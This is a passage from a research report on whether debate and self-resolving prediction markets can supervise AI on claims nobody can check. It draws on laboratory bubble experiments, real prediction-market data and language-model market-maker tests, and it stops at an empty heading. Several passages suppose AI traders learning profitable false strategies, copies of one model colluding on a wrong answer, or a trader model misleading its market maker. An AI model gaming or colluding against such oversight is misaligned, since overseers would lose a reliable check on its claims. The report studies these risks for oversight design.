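The second condition is harder to meet than the complexity results suggest. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy may exist that the debaters can't learn. They study debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and see only one verdict per debate. In some of their examples, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also expect an AI system's main advantage over people to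 be knowledge of the world that people lack, rather than computing power. A judge who knows nothing about invoices can still check an addition, but can't check an unfamiliar fact about chemistry the same way.

A judge's errors can also multiply. In ordinary learning from corrections, each wrong correction leads to about one extra mistake in the long run. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some debate problems, in the worst case, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If d is 20, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 1,000 wrong answers. So a judge who is right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee answers that are right 99% of the time.

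*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats debate as only one of several requirements. It also calls for good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible arguments to find the winning ones.

Random errors by judges are easier to handle than shared ones, because an overseer can average them out by asking more people. Irving warns that systematic bias can break debate before the choice of protocol matters, although some protocols may withstand some kinds of bias. One of his examples is AI-written safety research, which many organizations plan to check with methods like these. He writes that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If every available judge has that bias, a debate about a flawed scheme can end in approval, and a market-making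 predictor will correctly predict that approval.

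## Do laboratory traders track value when no payoff comes?

Traders can try to predict a judge's opinion even if the judge is wrong. Two of the earlier views disagree about what happens when there is neither a judge nor an outcome. Economists who study resale expect prices to drift away from value, while supporters of self-resolving markets, which pay traders according to a later price, expect people to bet on the question anyway. Laboratory markets can test this because the experimenter sets the asset's value and can compare the price with it.

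### Bubbles with a known end

The standard experiment includes a payoff. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988) had groups of about nine to twelve people trade shares for 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every share paid the same random dividend, and everyone knew the odds. With 15 periods and an average dividend of $0.24, a share is worth $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after the first dividend and $0.24 just before the last.

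Nobody had private information, and anyone could do this sum. Yet in 14 of the 22 experiments the price rose above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Williams and colleagues found that prices moved roughly as follows, where a is a positive number:

change in average price = −(average dividend) + a × (bids − offers in the previous period).

When bids and offers balanced, the price fell by about one dividend per period, just as the value did. When bids outnumbered offers, the price fell by less or rose. Williams and colleagues attribute the surplus bids to hopes of a capital gain that the traders had brought with them, since nothing in the rules encouraged them.

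Economists have repeated this experiment many times. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers. Bubbles shrink as traders gain experience, but Porter and Smith write in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that only groups with shared experience of the market come to trade at the asset's value.

Confusion may explain part of the effect. Few people have owned a share whose value falls on a fixed schedule, and bubbles mostly disappeared when experimenters described the asset as stock in a gold mine that would run out. Bubbles are also much rarer when the asset pays only once, at the end, as a prediction contract does. So the 1988 result alone is weak evidence that a contract on a research plan would be overpriced.

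### Selling before the payoff

*Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors* (Hirota and Sunder, 2007) reports an experiment that is closer to trading on an unresolved claim. In long-horizon sessions, investors could hold their shares to maturity and collect the dividends. In short-horizon sessions, trading stopped before the dividend due in period 30, and investors received a predicted price for their shares instead.

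Prices converged to the value of the dividends in the long-horizon sessions, but their level and path became indeterminate in the short-horizon sessions.

Hirota and Sunder attribute the difference to the direction in which investors reasoned. Suppose a share will pay $1 in period 30. A buyer in period 29 should pay about $1, so a buyer in period 28 can expect to resell at about $1, and so on back to the present. Investors who will leave in period 15 can't easily start from the end, because they would have to trust that everyone after them will reason the same way. Looking at recent prices is easier. If the last three were $1.20, $1.30 and $1.40, investors may expect $1.50 next and bid accordingly, and their bids make the forecast come true.

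*Stock Market as a 'Beauty Contest'* (2002), an earlier version of the study, also reports that without bubbles, shares ended up with the people to whom they were worth most, and investors' final wealth differed little. With bubbles, who held the shares and how wealth was distributed became unpredictable. In a trader ensemble, unpredictable wealth would also make each trader's influence over the price unpredictable.

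Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets*, gave the two motives to different people. Some investors collected dividends, while others could profit only from a rise in the price. The two groups resemble Demski's collectors and investors. When the market contained only the second group, prices were further from the asset's value and more volatile. An earlier version, *Speculation and Price Indeterminancy in Financial Markets*, used overlapping generations, in which early investors sold to later ones. It attributes the pricing errors to the difficulty of forming rational expectations about what later investors will pay.

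These findings favour the resale view. In the speculators' market, someone would eventually collect the dividend, but that didn't keep the price near the dividend's value while the collectors were absent.

### Buying something worthless

A contract can't be worth more than $1, and in economic theory such a ceiling prevents rational bubbles. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) tested this argument on 234 business students in Toulouse, using an asset that everyone knew was worthless.

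Students traded in groups of three, in a random order they weren't told. The first could buy the asset at a price of 1, 10, 100 or a higher power of ten, and each resale multiplied the price by ten. Each student started with €1. They kept it if they refused to buy, ended up with €10 if they bought and resold, and lost it if they bought and couldn't resell. The experimenter paid the rest of the price and took the rest of the gains and losses.

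Students could learn something about their position from the price. Anyone who saw a price of 1 had to be first. In three of the four versions, the opening price had a maximum of 1, 100 or 10,000, so anyone who saw a price 100 times that maximum had to be last. That person should refuse to buy, and by backward reasoning so should everyone before them. In the fourth version, which had no maximum, nobody could be sure of being last, so a bubble can form even if everyone is rational.

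| What the student could infer | Version | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly last | Any maximum | 10% (3 of 29) |
| Certainly not last | Any maximum | 77% |
| Certainly not last | Maximum of 10,000 | 92% |
| Certainly not last | No maximum | 100% |
| Last with a chance of 1/2 or 4/7 | Maximum of 10,000 | 64% |
| Last with a chance of 4/7 | No maximum | 54% |

The ceiling discouraged people close to it but had little effect on the rest. Students bought more often when it took more steps of reasoning to see why they shouldn't, and when they were less likely to be last. Measured differences in their attitudes to risk explained little, as did the price itself.

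Many of these purchases made sense given how the others behaved. If a tenth of last-placed students buy, the person just before them expects about €1.03 from buying, slightly more than the €1 from refusing. A few obvious mistakes can therefore justify a purchase by someone who wouldn't make them. With no maximum, a student with a 4/7 chance of being last could expect about €2.30 from buying, because 54% of the others bought. Moinas and Pouget found that the data fit a model in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it costs them, and don't know how careful the others are.

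Experience helped only a little. Students who played five times with different partners bought slightly less often, as did executives on a business course.

Buying to resell is far more tempting in this game than in a prediction market. A student could turn €1 into €10, so a 10% chance of resale was enough to break even. Someone who buys YES at $0.50 to resell at $0.55 needs a 91% chance of finding a buyer, if the contract is otherwise worthless. The experiment is good evidence that traders won't reason backward from a distant ceiling, but it is a poor guide to how large a bubble in a $1 contract would be.

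### Betting on the question anyway

The opposing evidence comes from markets that pay according to their own prices. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) start from the idea that traders who will receive the closing price want to bet on whatever the others are betting on. The question is the only thing they can all see, so the natural choice is to answer it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call this the face-value hypothesis.

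The experiment had six participants, four students in England and two professionals in Australia. In each of ten rounds, the six were split at random into two markets of three, and both markets had to estimate the share of black balls in the same urn. One market paid according to the true share and the other according to its own closing price. Traders received the results of five random draws, one a minute, and could bet under Hanson's logarithmic rule. Each market closed between one and two minutes after the last draw, at a time the traders didn't know.

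The self-resolving markets were more accurate, but almost entirely because of one round. The ninth urn was 28% black, and the ordinary market closed at 72% while the self-resolving one closed at 24%.

| Average squared error | Ordinary | Self-resolving | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten urns | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Without the ninth urn | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.110 |

Ten pairs of markets are too few to show that either kind is better. But both kinds did far better than a constant guess of 50%, which shows that a self-resolving price can contain a good deal of information.

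*Self-resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) repeated the comparison in a larger online experiment. The two kinds of market were almost equally accurate, and prices in matching markets moved together much more than prices in randomly paired ones. According to Lehmann, traders used play money and only the most successful one received a bonus.

In *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012) compared an ordinary market with three whose payoffs did not depend on the outcome. One paid the closing price at a fixed time, another paid the closing price at a random time, and the third paid the volume-weighted average price over the whole period. All three did almost as well as the ordinary market. Trading was similar until the last few hours, when traders in a market with a known closing time have the most reason to push the price.

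Lehmann finds this less reassuring than it sounds. The experiment had only 78 participants across four groups, and on yes-or-no questions none of the self-resolving markets did better than chance. Random guessing would have had a 36% chance of beating even the ordinary market. If the traders knew almost nothing about those questions, there was little information for the payment rule to lose.

### Why the results differ

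The payment rule can't be the whole explanation. Investors in Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon sessions received a predicted price, and traders in the self-resolving urn markets received a closing price. In both cases the experimenters knew the asset's true value but didn't pay it. Yet prices drifted away from that value in the short-horizon sessions and stayed close to it in the urn markets.

Prices can stray from an asset's value even when that value is obvious. Everyone in the 1988 experiments knew the odds of each dividend, and everyone in the bubble game knew the asset was worthless. But traders in both could profit by ignoring the value, buying first and selling to someone more optimistic. Under the face-value hypothesis, traders will coordinate on the question if nothing else stands out, but a rising price also stands out, so they could coordinate on that instead.

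The urn markets made it harder for a price to keep rising. The market maker let traders bet against a high price as easily as on it, and Moinas and Pouget note that laboratory bubbles tend to disappear when people can sell short. Traders also received a new draw every minute. If one trader pushed the price to 90% without evidence, the other two might have draws that suggested 30%, and they could profit by pushing the price back down if they expected later bets to follow the draws. A market on a research plan, by contrast, might get most of its evidence in the first week and then trade for years without any more.

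How long a market runs probably matters too. The urn markets in the 2018 experiment lasted roughly six minutes and closed soon after the last draw, leaving little time for a trend to form or for traders to learn to follow one. No experiment here varied only the length of a self-resolving market, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Misunderstanding could have pushed the results in opposite directions. People in the 1988 design who don't realize that the value is falling will overpay, while people in a self-resolving market who think they are being paid for the truth will tell it. Lehmann describes the share of Ahlstrom-Vij's online participants who passed a comprehension check as "shockingly low", and suspects that many didn't know how the two markets differed. If so, the markets' equal accuracy is weak evidence of what happens when traders understand the rule.

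The smaller experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams phoned the participants two days later, and four of the six could explain both payment rules. One had used the same strategy under both because there seemed to be no other basis for trading. But the instructions had told traders that the closing price "represents the market's judgment" of the probability, which may have suggested what to coordinate on. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams accept that they can't rule this out, and point out that such a prompt would be easy to add to a real market.

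What traders learn from experience also depends on what gets rewarded. In the 1988 design, the dividends eventually run out and leave the last buyers with a loss, so groups that trade together again learn to keep prices near the value. Without that loss, they may learn something else. The online workers in a peer prediction game, for example, learned to give false reports, though their screens showed what each of the four possible pairs of answers would pay. A self-resolving market is harder to exploit than that game, but participants in the urn experiments had little chance to try exploiting one.

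### Clues that cost something

Every trader in the urn markets received evidence without having to work for it. Finding a flaw in a research plan takes effort, and the payment rule may affect how much effort traders put in.

Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants had to say which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the correct one. They could first draw a marble from the correct box, but only if they completed an extra unpaid task. One group earned a flat fee, another earned money from a bet on the correct answer, and a third from peer betting, in which the payment depends on other people's answers. The group betting on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer-betting group and then the flat-fee group. Those who did more tasks also gave more accurate answers.

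Payments based on other people's answers can motivate some research, but less than payments based on the truth. The equal accuracy in Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment may be a best case, because the experiment left out research, which suffers most when the outcome is missing.

Nobody in the urn experiments was trying to mislead the market either. Ordinary prediction markets have resisted manipulation well, because traders can profit by betting against a false price and waiting for the outcome. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that in a self-resolving market, traders might abandon the convention of answering the question at the first sign of manipulation. If they suspect that someone will force the closing price to 90%, they do best to bet on 90% themselves.

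### What carries over to AI traders

Findings that depend on the market's structure are the most likely to carry over to programs. A program that must sell before any payoff has to forecast what others will pay, as Hirota and Sunder's investors did. A program with a limited virtual budget resembles a student in the bubble game, who could lose at most €1 while the experimenter covered any further loss.

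Collectors should also play the same role in a market of programs. In forecasting experiments with people, a modest share of participants with long horizons was enough to make prices converge to the asset's value. On a claim that never settles, those participants would have to be reviewers whom the overseer funds as collectors. How many a market of programs would need is an open question.

Results that depend on human confusion are a poor guide to how AI traders would behave. An overseer can give an AI trader the exact payment formula and test whether it can calculate what each bet will earn. This should reduce mistakes from misreading a dividend schedule, but it would also remove any accuracy that came from traders wrongly believing that the truth would determine their pay.

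People may also answer honestly because they prefer to, which is one reason Ahlstrom-Vij expects the truth to be the natural thing to coordinate on. Whether a program also tends to answer honestly depends on its training. If the training rewards only trading profits, the program could learn the most profitable strategy over thousands of rounds, as the online workers did in much less time. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than strangers do, whether on the truth or on the answer to an easier question, such as how well a plan is written.

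Letting traders exchange reasons might help. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose a self-resolving play-money market with a chat, for experts whose private information is too varied to describe in advance. They show that it can reach an equilibrium in which participants share that information directly. An overseer could then read the evidence as well as the price. The result is theoretical, and a chat would make it easier for programs to agree on a false answer.

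An overseer could run the urn experiment on the programs before trusting them with a research plan. The overseer would know what each urn contained but pay only the closing price, charge for every draw, include a program that profits from a false price, and continue for thousands of rounds. If prices stopped tracking the urns' contents, the same traders would be a bad choice for claims that nobody can check. Even if prices kept tracking them, the overseer would still have to find out whether the programs behave the same way on questions less clear than the colour of a ball.

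## Do real markets on distant or disputed questions stay informative?

Traders on public platforms already bet on questions much less clear than the colour of a ball, and some of those questions take years to settle. Once they settle, anyone can check whether contracts that traded at $0.70 paid out about 70% of the time. Forecasters call prices "well calibrated" if they pass this test.

### Calibration far from settlement

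Page and Clemen applied the test to 1,787 markets that lasted more than a month, with over 500,000 trades in total. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement. Further from settlement, they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Only traders willing to accept a low return on their money could have profited from the errors.

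Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, separating them by subject and by time left to settlement. For each group, Le fitted the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the price and P is how often contracts at that price paid out. Perfect calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to $0.50. The table applies Le's values of b for Kalshi to a price of $0.70, leaving a out for simplicity.

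| How often a $0.70 contract pays | Final hour | One week to one month before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 72% | 69% |

Political prices stand out because they are too close to $0.50 even in the final hour, and Le found the same bias on Polymarket. A week to a month ahead, a political contract priced at $0.70 is about 13 cents too low. Forgone interest can't explain that gap, since a month's interest at 4% a year is a third of a cent on the dollar. Thin trading doesn't look like the cause either, because the typical political contract on Kalshi had 127 trades, compared with 47 for the typical contract across all subjects. Of the political contracts past their closing date, 5.9% never got a clear verdict,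 but even if traders had expected a 50-50 payout that often, the fair price would have fallen only from $0.83 to $0.81.

Disagreement among traders may explain more. If Manski's traders, who have equal budgets, hold beliefs spread evenly between 0.66 and 1, their average belief is 0.83, but the market clears at about $0.75. It clears there because the share of traders who want YES has to equal the price. This gap between price and average belief doesn't depend on waiting, so it could also appear in a virtual-money market where holding a contract costs nothing.

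Sports prices, by contrast, are close to right in the last few days and badly off more than a month ahead. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also finds that calibration in sports contracts depends sharply on the time left. Delay is a more plausible explanation here, but ordinary interest is too low to account for the error. At 4% annual interest, a claim that everyone thinks is 81% likely can stay at $0.70 without attracting buyers only if settlement is nearly four years away. Traders may want a much higher return, however, if they could use the same cash for other bets.

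*Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets* reports that markets were accurate at both long and short horizons, including in comparison with the natural alternatives. This is compatible with the evidence that distance biases prices, because a price of $0.70 for an event that is 81% likely is biased but may still be more accurate than any other available forecast. Someone who knows the bias can correct for it by reading $0.70 as 81%. But estimating b takes many similar settled contracts, so nobody can calculate the correction for a kind of question that never settles.

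### Thin trading

Obscure questions attract few traders whether or not they are distant. In the Asterisk analysis, higher volume went with higher accuracy for markets that lasted at least 90 days, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship. A long-running market may therefore need more money than a short one to be accurate, yet the distant questions that policymakers care about often attract very little. Even Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 in trading each.

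Pricing errors can last a long time when few people trade. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi placed random trades on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The trades contained no information, yet they still affected prices weeks later, especially in markets with few traders.

Chen and colleagues' study covers 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?". These markets settled as YES 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The error appeared within a day of opening, even when the person asking never traded. Other traders evidently took the stated goal at face value, and the correction came late. The person's own orders supplied 38% of the eventual movement towards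 the right answer, while the creators of markets on outside events supplied 9%.

Bets about an AI system could have the same weakness if its developers know things that outside traders don't. The thesis writer could make money by betting on what they knew before Friday. A developer has no such incentive if the question never settles. Recalibrating prices afterwards wouldn't help much, because the main problem was that prices didn't distinguish people who would succeed from those who wouldn't. A correction based on earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

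### A contract that everyone expects to lose

Delay has a much clearer effect when traders agree on the answer. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year was trading at $0.03. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a trader could have won about $13,000 by betting on NO, but only by locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year. The formula for the range in which nobody trades gives almost the same price as the market. With nine months left and a 4% annual return available elsewhere, selling a worthless contract makes sense only above about $0.029.

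That explains why nobody pushed the price to zero, but not why anyone bought YES. According to the post, buyers expected other traders to run short of cash. Suppose someone buys YES at $0.03 while another trader pays $0.97 for NO. In November, the second trader wants the money back for a better bet on the New York mayoral election. If they give up their NO for $0.95, the holder of YES collects $0.05.

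The same trade had worked in the 2024 US election. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky and other safe Republican states cost about $0.003. On election day they cost about $0.015, because people who had bet against her there needed cash for other election bets. Anyone who bought in late October and sold on election day made five times their money, even though almost nobody thought Harris could win those states. Harrison and Kreps's speculators disagree about what a share will pay, whereas these traders could agree completely about Kentucky and disagree only about how badly others would soon want cash.

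A prominent Manifold user who knew the largest holders of YES on the Jesus contract said that this was part of their motive. The rest of their motive had to do with rewards. Polymarket pays people to post offers, and, according to a comment on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, they must offer to buy as well as to sell when the price is below $0.10. The payments therefore give traders a reason to bid for a contract they know is worthless. Interest on holdings should lower the price by making it cheaper to hold NO. It is unclear whether it has done so on Polymarket, and Maresca's simulated markets remain the closest test.

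Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people had put $3.3 million on the contract by the end of 2025. A bet on NO in April earned the equivalent of 5.5% a year, more than a US Treasury bill. That return implies that YES cost roughly a cent more than the interest NO bettors gave up could explain, assuming a 4% rate.

### Whether cheap contracts in general cost too much

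*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines every Polymarket contract settled by March 2026. Purchases below $0.10 lost 19% of the money spent on them, although the margin of error includes zero. The average loss is 6% if every contract counts equally, but it becomes a 4% gain if related contracts are grouped by event and every event counts equally. Cheap contracts on politics and crypto lost money by both of the first two measures, while those on sports made money. The bias therefore exists but is not a general law of prediction markets.

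The study also allows some comparisons between possible causes of the losses. If thin trading caused them, they should be smaller in contracts that people had already traded heavily. If locked-up cash caused them, they should be smaller where Polymarket lets traders share collateral, so one dollar can back contracts on all the candidates in an election instead of just one.

| Purchases below $0.10 | Return if held to settlement |
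|---|---|
| Contracts with the least previous trading | −4% |
| Contracts with the most previous trading | −29% |
| Collateral not shared | −10% |
| Collateral shared | −26% |

Both comparisons show the opposite of what the simple explanations predict. But they compare different events, so they don't prove that heavy trading or shared collateral causes losses. Popular elections have plenty of both, but they also attract people who bet for fun, which may explain the losses.

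Some evidence suggests that traders can profit by reselling contracts before they settle. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed $65 million in purchases of cheap contracts in which the buyer had posted an offer and waited for a seller. Other people were trading the same contracts at prices 5% higher five minutes later and 7% higher a day later, but by settlement the purchases had lost 36%. A buyer who resold quickly might have made money even though the contracts were bad bets on the event. However, the later prices may include trades at a seller's asking price, which the original buyer couldn't necessarily have got, so buyers may not have been able to realize all of the early gain.

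### Betting on a price

In early 2026 Polymarket listed a contract on Jesus returning before 2027, then a second contract on the price of the first. The second would pay if that price was above $0.05 during a particular hour on 17 February. Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, reports that the first contract had been trading at around $0.025. Holders of the second contract had a reason to buy the first, and its price rose to $0.047 on 10 February. People traded over $665,000 on the second contract, which paid nothing because the price of the first never reached $0.05.

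No news about the claim had arrived. With nearly eleven months left and 4% available elsewhere, nobody gains by selling a worthless contract for less than about $0.034, so the price could move freely below that level. To push it higher, buyers had to outspend people who could profit by selling to them, and they ran out of money or became unwilling to risk more just short of the target. The first contract was still at $0.04 after the second had expired.

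In September 2024, something similar happened with far more at stake. Harris was trading at about $0.47 and Donald Trump at $0.51, and Polymarket had a separate contract on which candidate would lead for most of a three-hour period. One trader bet about $2.5 million as part of an attempt to put Harris ahead for those three hours. The economist Rajiv Sethi, whom Edelstein quotes, warns that such moves can affect morale, fundraising and turnout in a real election.

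These side contracts are small self-resolving markets, since they pay according to a price at a known time. Traders in the laboratory versions mostly answered the question they were asked, but on Polymarket, people with money on the side contract tried to move the price. This supports the case for hiding the closing time and for keeping traders from holding bets elsewhere that depend on the price.

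### Betting on the ruling

The best-known dispute on Polymarket concerns a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers that the BBC and other outlets called a suit. Everyone could see the photographs, so the remaining uncertainty was about how holders of the UMA token would vote. The contract first looked set to settle as YES, but token holders disputed this and it settled as NO. Estimates of the money involved run from over $100 million, in Scott Alexander's column *Mantic Monday* (2026), to over $200 million, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*.

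A trader who was certain the jacket was a suit, but gave the vote only a 30% chance of going that way, should have paid no more than $0.30 for YES. Voters also had an incentive to predict the majority, because UMA takes tokens from those who vote for the losing side and gives them to the winners. Alexander compares this with Keynes's beauty contest, and adds that the truth is usually the easiest answer for voters to agree on. Token holders also want people to trust the system, because that raises the value of their tokens.

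The voters who resolve a market can converge on the wrong answer. In March 2025, holders of YES on a contract about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States called for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away, although no final agreement existed. According to Alexander, the vote was moving towards YES when an employee announced, with two minutes left, that the company favoured NO. Voters normally follow such announcements, but they had no time to switch. The company then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and the result was 99% for YES.

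Some contracts settle wrongly because their rules name a particular source. One on the end of the 2025 US government shutdown depended on a government website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website changed on the 13th, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. Another contract depended on a map of the war in Ukraine. Hours before it settled, someone at the institute that produces the map wrongly marked the town of Myrnohrad as captured by Russia. The contract, which had been trading near zero, paid out as YES.

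Disputes like these are rare. Alexander notes that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand. Of the disputed votes he discusses, he thinks the voting system really broke down only in the one on the mineral deal. In the others, people disagreed honestly about unclear rules. This should not reassure an overseer much, because "this research plan is safe" is much more like "Zelensky wore a suit" than like the result of a football match, and there is no photograph to consult.

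Disputes also affect what calibration studies measure. The studies compare prices with how contracts settled, even when the settlement was mistaken. They count a trader who predicted the mineral ruling as accurate and one who correctly judged that there was no deal as wrong. A market can therefore score as perfectly calibrated even if its prices are a poor guide to what happened.

Andrew Hall, the political economist who wrote the a16z crypto article, proposes replacing the voters with a language model. The platform would fix the exact model and instructions before trading starts, and traders could inspect both. Hall argues that the model only has to be predictable, since traders can allow for its known quirks. That would make settlement harder to corrupt. But the price would then reflect those quirks too, so an overseer who wants to know about the plan would get a forecast of the model's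 opinion of it.

### Questions that nobody settled

Calibration studies also leave out contracts that never received a verdict. On Kalshi, these are 1.4% of contracts past their closing date. Manifold has more, because a market's creator usually settles it and may lose interest or cancel it. Chen and colleagues counted what had happened by late October 2026 to yes-or-no markets due to close before July.

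| | Settled as YES or NO | Cancelled | Settled at a probability | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside events (87,457 markets) | 90.8% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| The creator's own future (6,475 markets) | 92.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The 9% of markets without a verdict could matter a great deal. Among the settled markets on outside events, prices were one percentage point too high on average. Counting every market without a verdict as a NO would raise that to 4.7 points, while counting them all as YES would make prices 4.6 points too low. Neither extreme is likely, but Manifold's good record covers only questions that somebody was able and willing to settle.

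Markets on whether scientific findings replicate are a closer match for an overseer's problem. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues published the results of markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were repeating. For the 41 replications finished in time, the final price was on the correct side of $0.50 in 29 cases. The other three replications were late, so their prices couldn't be checked, but if traders couldn't tell in advance which ones would be late, they had the same reasons to be careful about all 44. These markets are therefore encouraging evidence for settling a random sample of claims, but they provide little evidence about claims that everyone knows will stay open.

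Lehmann describes bets that settle only when the payout has lost its value. Someone whom a company will pay at the end of the quarter has every reason to put the company's risk of bankruptcy at zero, because they won't be paid if it fails. Similarly, few people would pay much for a contract that rewards them after a global catastrophe, so a low price would be poor evidence that the risk is low.

### When only resale is left

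In most of these cases several causes are mixed together. Two markets outside forecasting come closer to isolating speculation.

The first example is housing. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own a home forever (a freehold) and others own it for a fixed period (a leasehold), sometimes more than 700 years. Owning a home after those 700 years is worth almost nothing today, so a freehold and a lease that long should cost nearly the same. A rational bubble needs an asset with no end date, so it could raise the price of freeholds but not of leaseholds. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2016), in *No-Bubble Condition*, compared the prices and found no sign of such a gap, even when many people thought there was a housing bubble.

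This is good evidence against one kind of bubble, but it doesn't rule out a speculative premium. A buyer who hopes to resell in five years can do so just as easily with a 700-year lease, so such a premium would raise both prices by the same amount and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

In the second market, a speculative premium is hard to deny. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, and it is worthless if the share stays above that price. In *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, Xiong and Yu (2011) studied more than a dozen Chinese put warrants from 2005 to 2008 whose shares had risen so far that the warrants were almost certain to expire worthless. The warrants still traded at substantial prices, and each changed hands more than three times a day on average.

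People paid well above zero for warrants that would soon be worth nothing. Xiong and Yu attribute these prices to differences of opinion combined with limits on short selling, as in Harrison and Kreps's model. Investors who knew that a warrant was worthless could refuse to buy it, but they couldn't easily bet against it. Thin trading obviously wasn't the cause, and neither was ambiguity, since anyone could look up the share price and the expiry date. Delay can't explain the prices either, because the warrants were about to expire.

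A Polymarket trader can bet against a claim by creating a YES and NO pair and selling the YES. This helps explain why a contract on the return of Jesus costs three or four cents instead of thirty. An overseer building a market for claims that never settle should keep that feature and make sure that at least some traders have enough money to use it.

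## Do language-model traders and debaters end at the truth?

The traders on Polymarket and in most laboratory markets were people, but an overseer's market would use language models. Researchers have tested models as market makers, bidders, forecasters and judges of research proposals. In most of these tests, the experimenters could check prices and verdicts against an answer key, which limited those tests to questions that somebody could settle.

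### A market maker and a trader from the same model

*From Competition to Coordination* tried a simplified version of Hubinger's market making, using prompts alone. One copy of a model, the market maker, answers a yes-or-no question and gives a probability. A second copy, the trader, writes the argument that should move that probability the furthest. The market maker then answers again after reading the trader's arguments. The exchange stops after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other. The method has no separate judge, so the market maker's own probability serves as the price.

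The experiment covered 16 models from OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The table shows each family's average accuracy gain, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
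| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Outside the Qwen family, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The Llama models' average gain of five points on misconceptions comes almost entirely from the 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained an average of one point.

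Mid-sized models tended to gain the most. On the justice questions, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points and its 235-billion-parameter model gained 0.4. The paper attributes this to mid-sized models being able to follow the arguments but still uncertain enough to revise their answers, while larger models have fewer mistakes to correct. If that is right, today's much stronger models might gain little on questions like these.

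It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the trader, because the market maker has had several more chances to think by its last answer. A better baseline would let a single model reconsider its answer just as often without seeing any arguments. The paper does report accuracy up to 8 points higher than debate, although in some setups debate improved more over its own starting accuracy.

### What the stopping rule detects

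Suppose the market maker gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The highest and lowest are 0.20 apart, so the procedure stops. But the answer has just changed from no to yes, and the probability might have reached 0.90 a few rounds later. A probability that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 also counts as settled, and the final answer then depends on when the procedure stops.

So the rule is a loose test of convergence. It doesn't test soundness, because a market maker that gives a false claim 0.90 three times in a row passes. The trader is a copy of the same model, so it may share the mistake and have no good argument against it. Starting the market maker from a different first answer would be a simple test of uniqueness.

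The researchers used the answer key only to grade the markets afterwards, not to pay either copy, so in that respect the markets were already unresolved. The choice of questions is a problem, though, because people had agreed on an answer to each one, and the models may well have read many of those answers in training. Further argument can help a model recall an answer from training, but for a claim like "this research plan is safe", there may be no answer to recall.

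The dilemmas come closest to unresolved claims, because their answer key records a community's moral judgments. A high score on them means that the market maker ended at the community's opinion, which is not necessarily the truth.

Another limitation the paper lists is its assumption that both copies act in good faith. A trader whose only goal is to move a number has a reason to mislead.

### Traders who misjudge themselves

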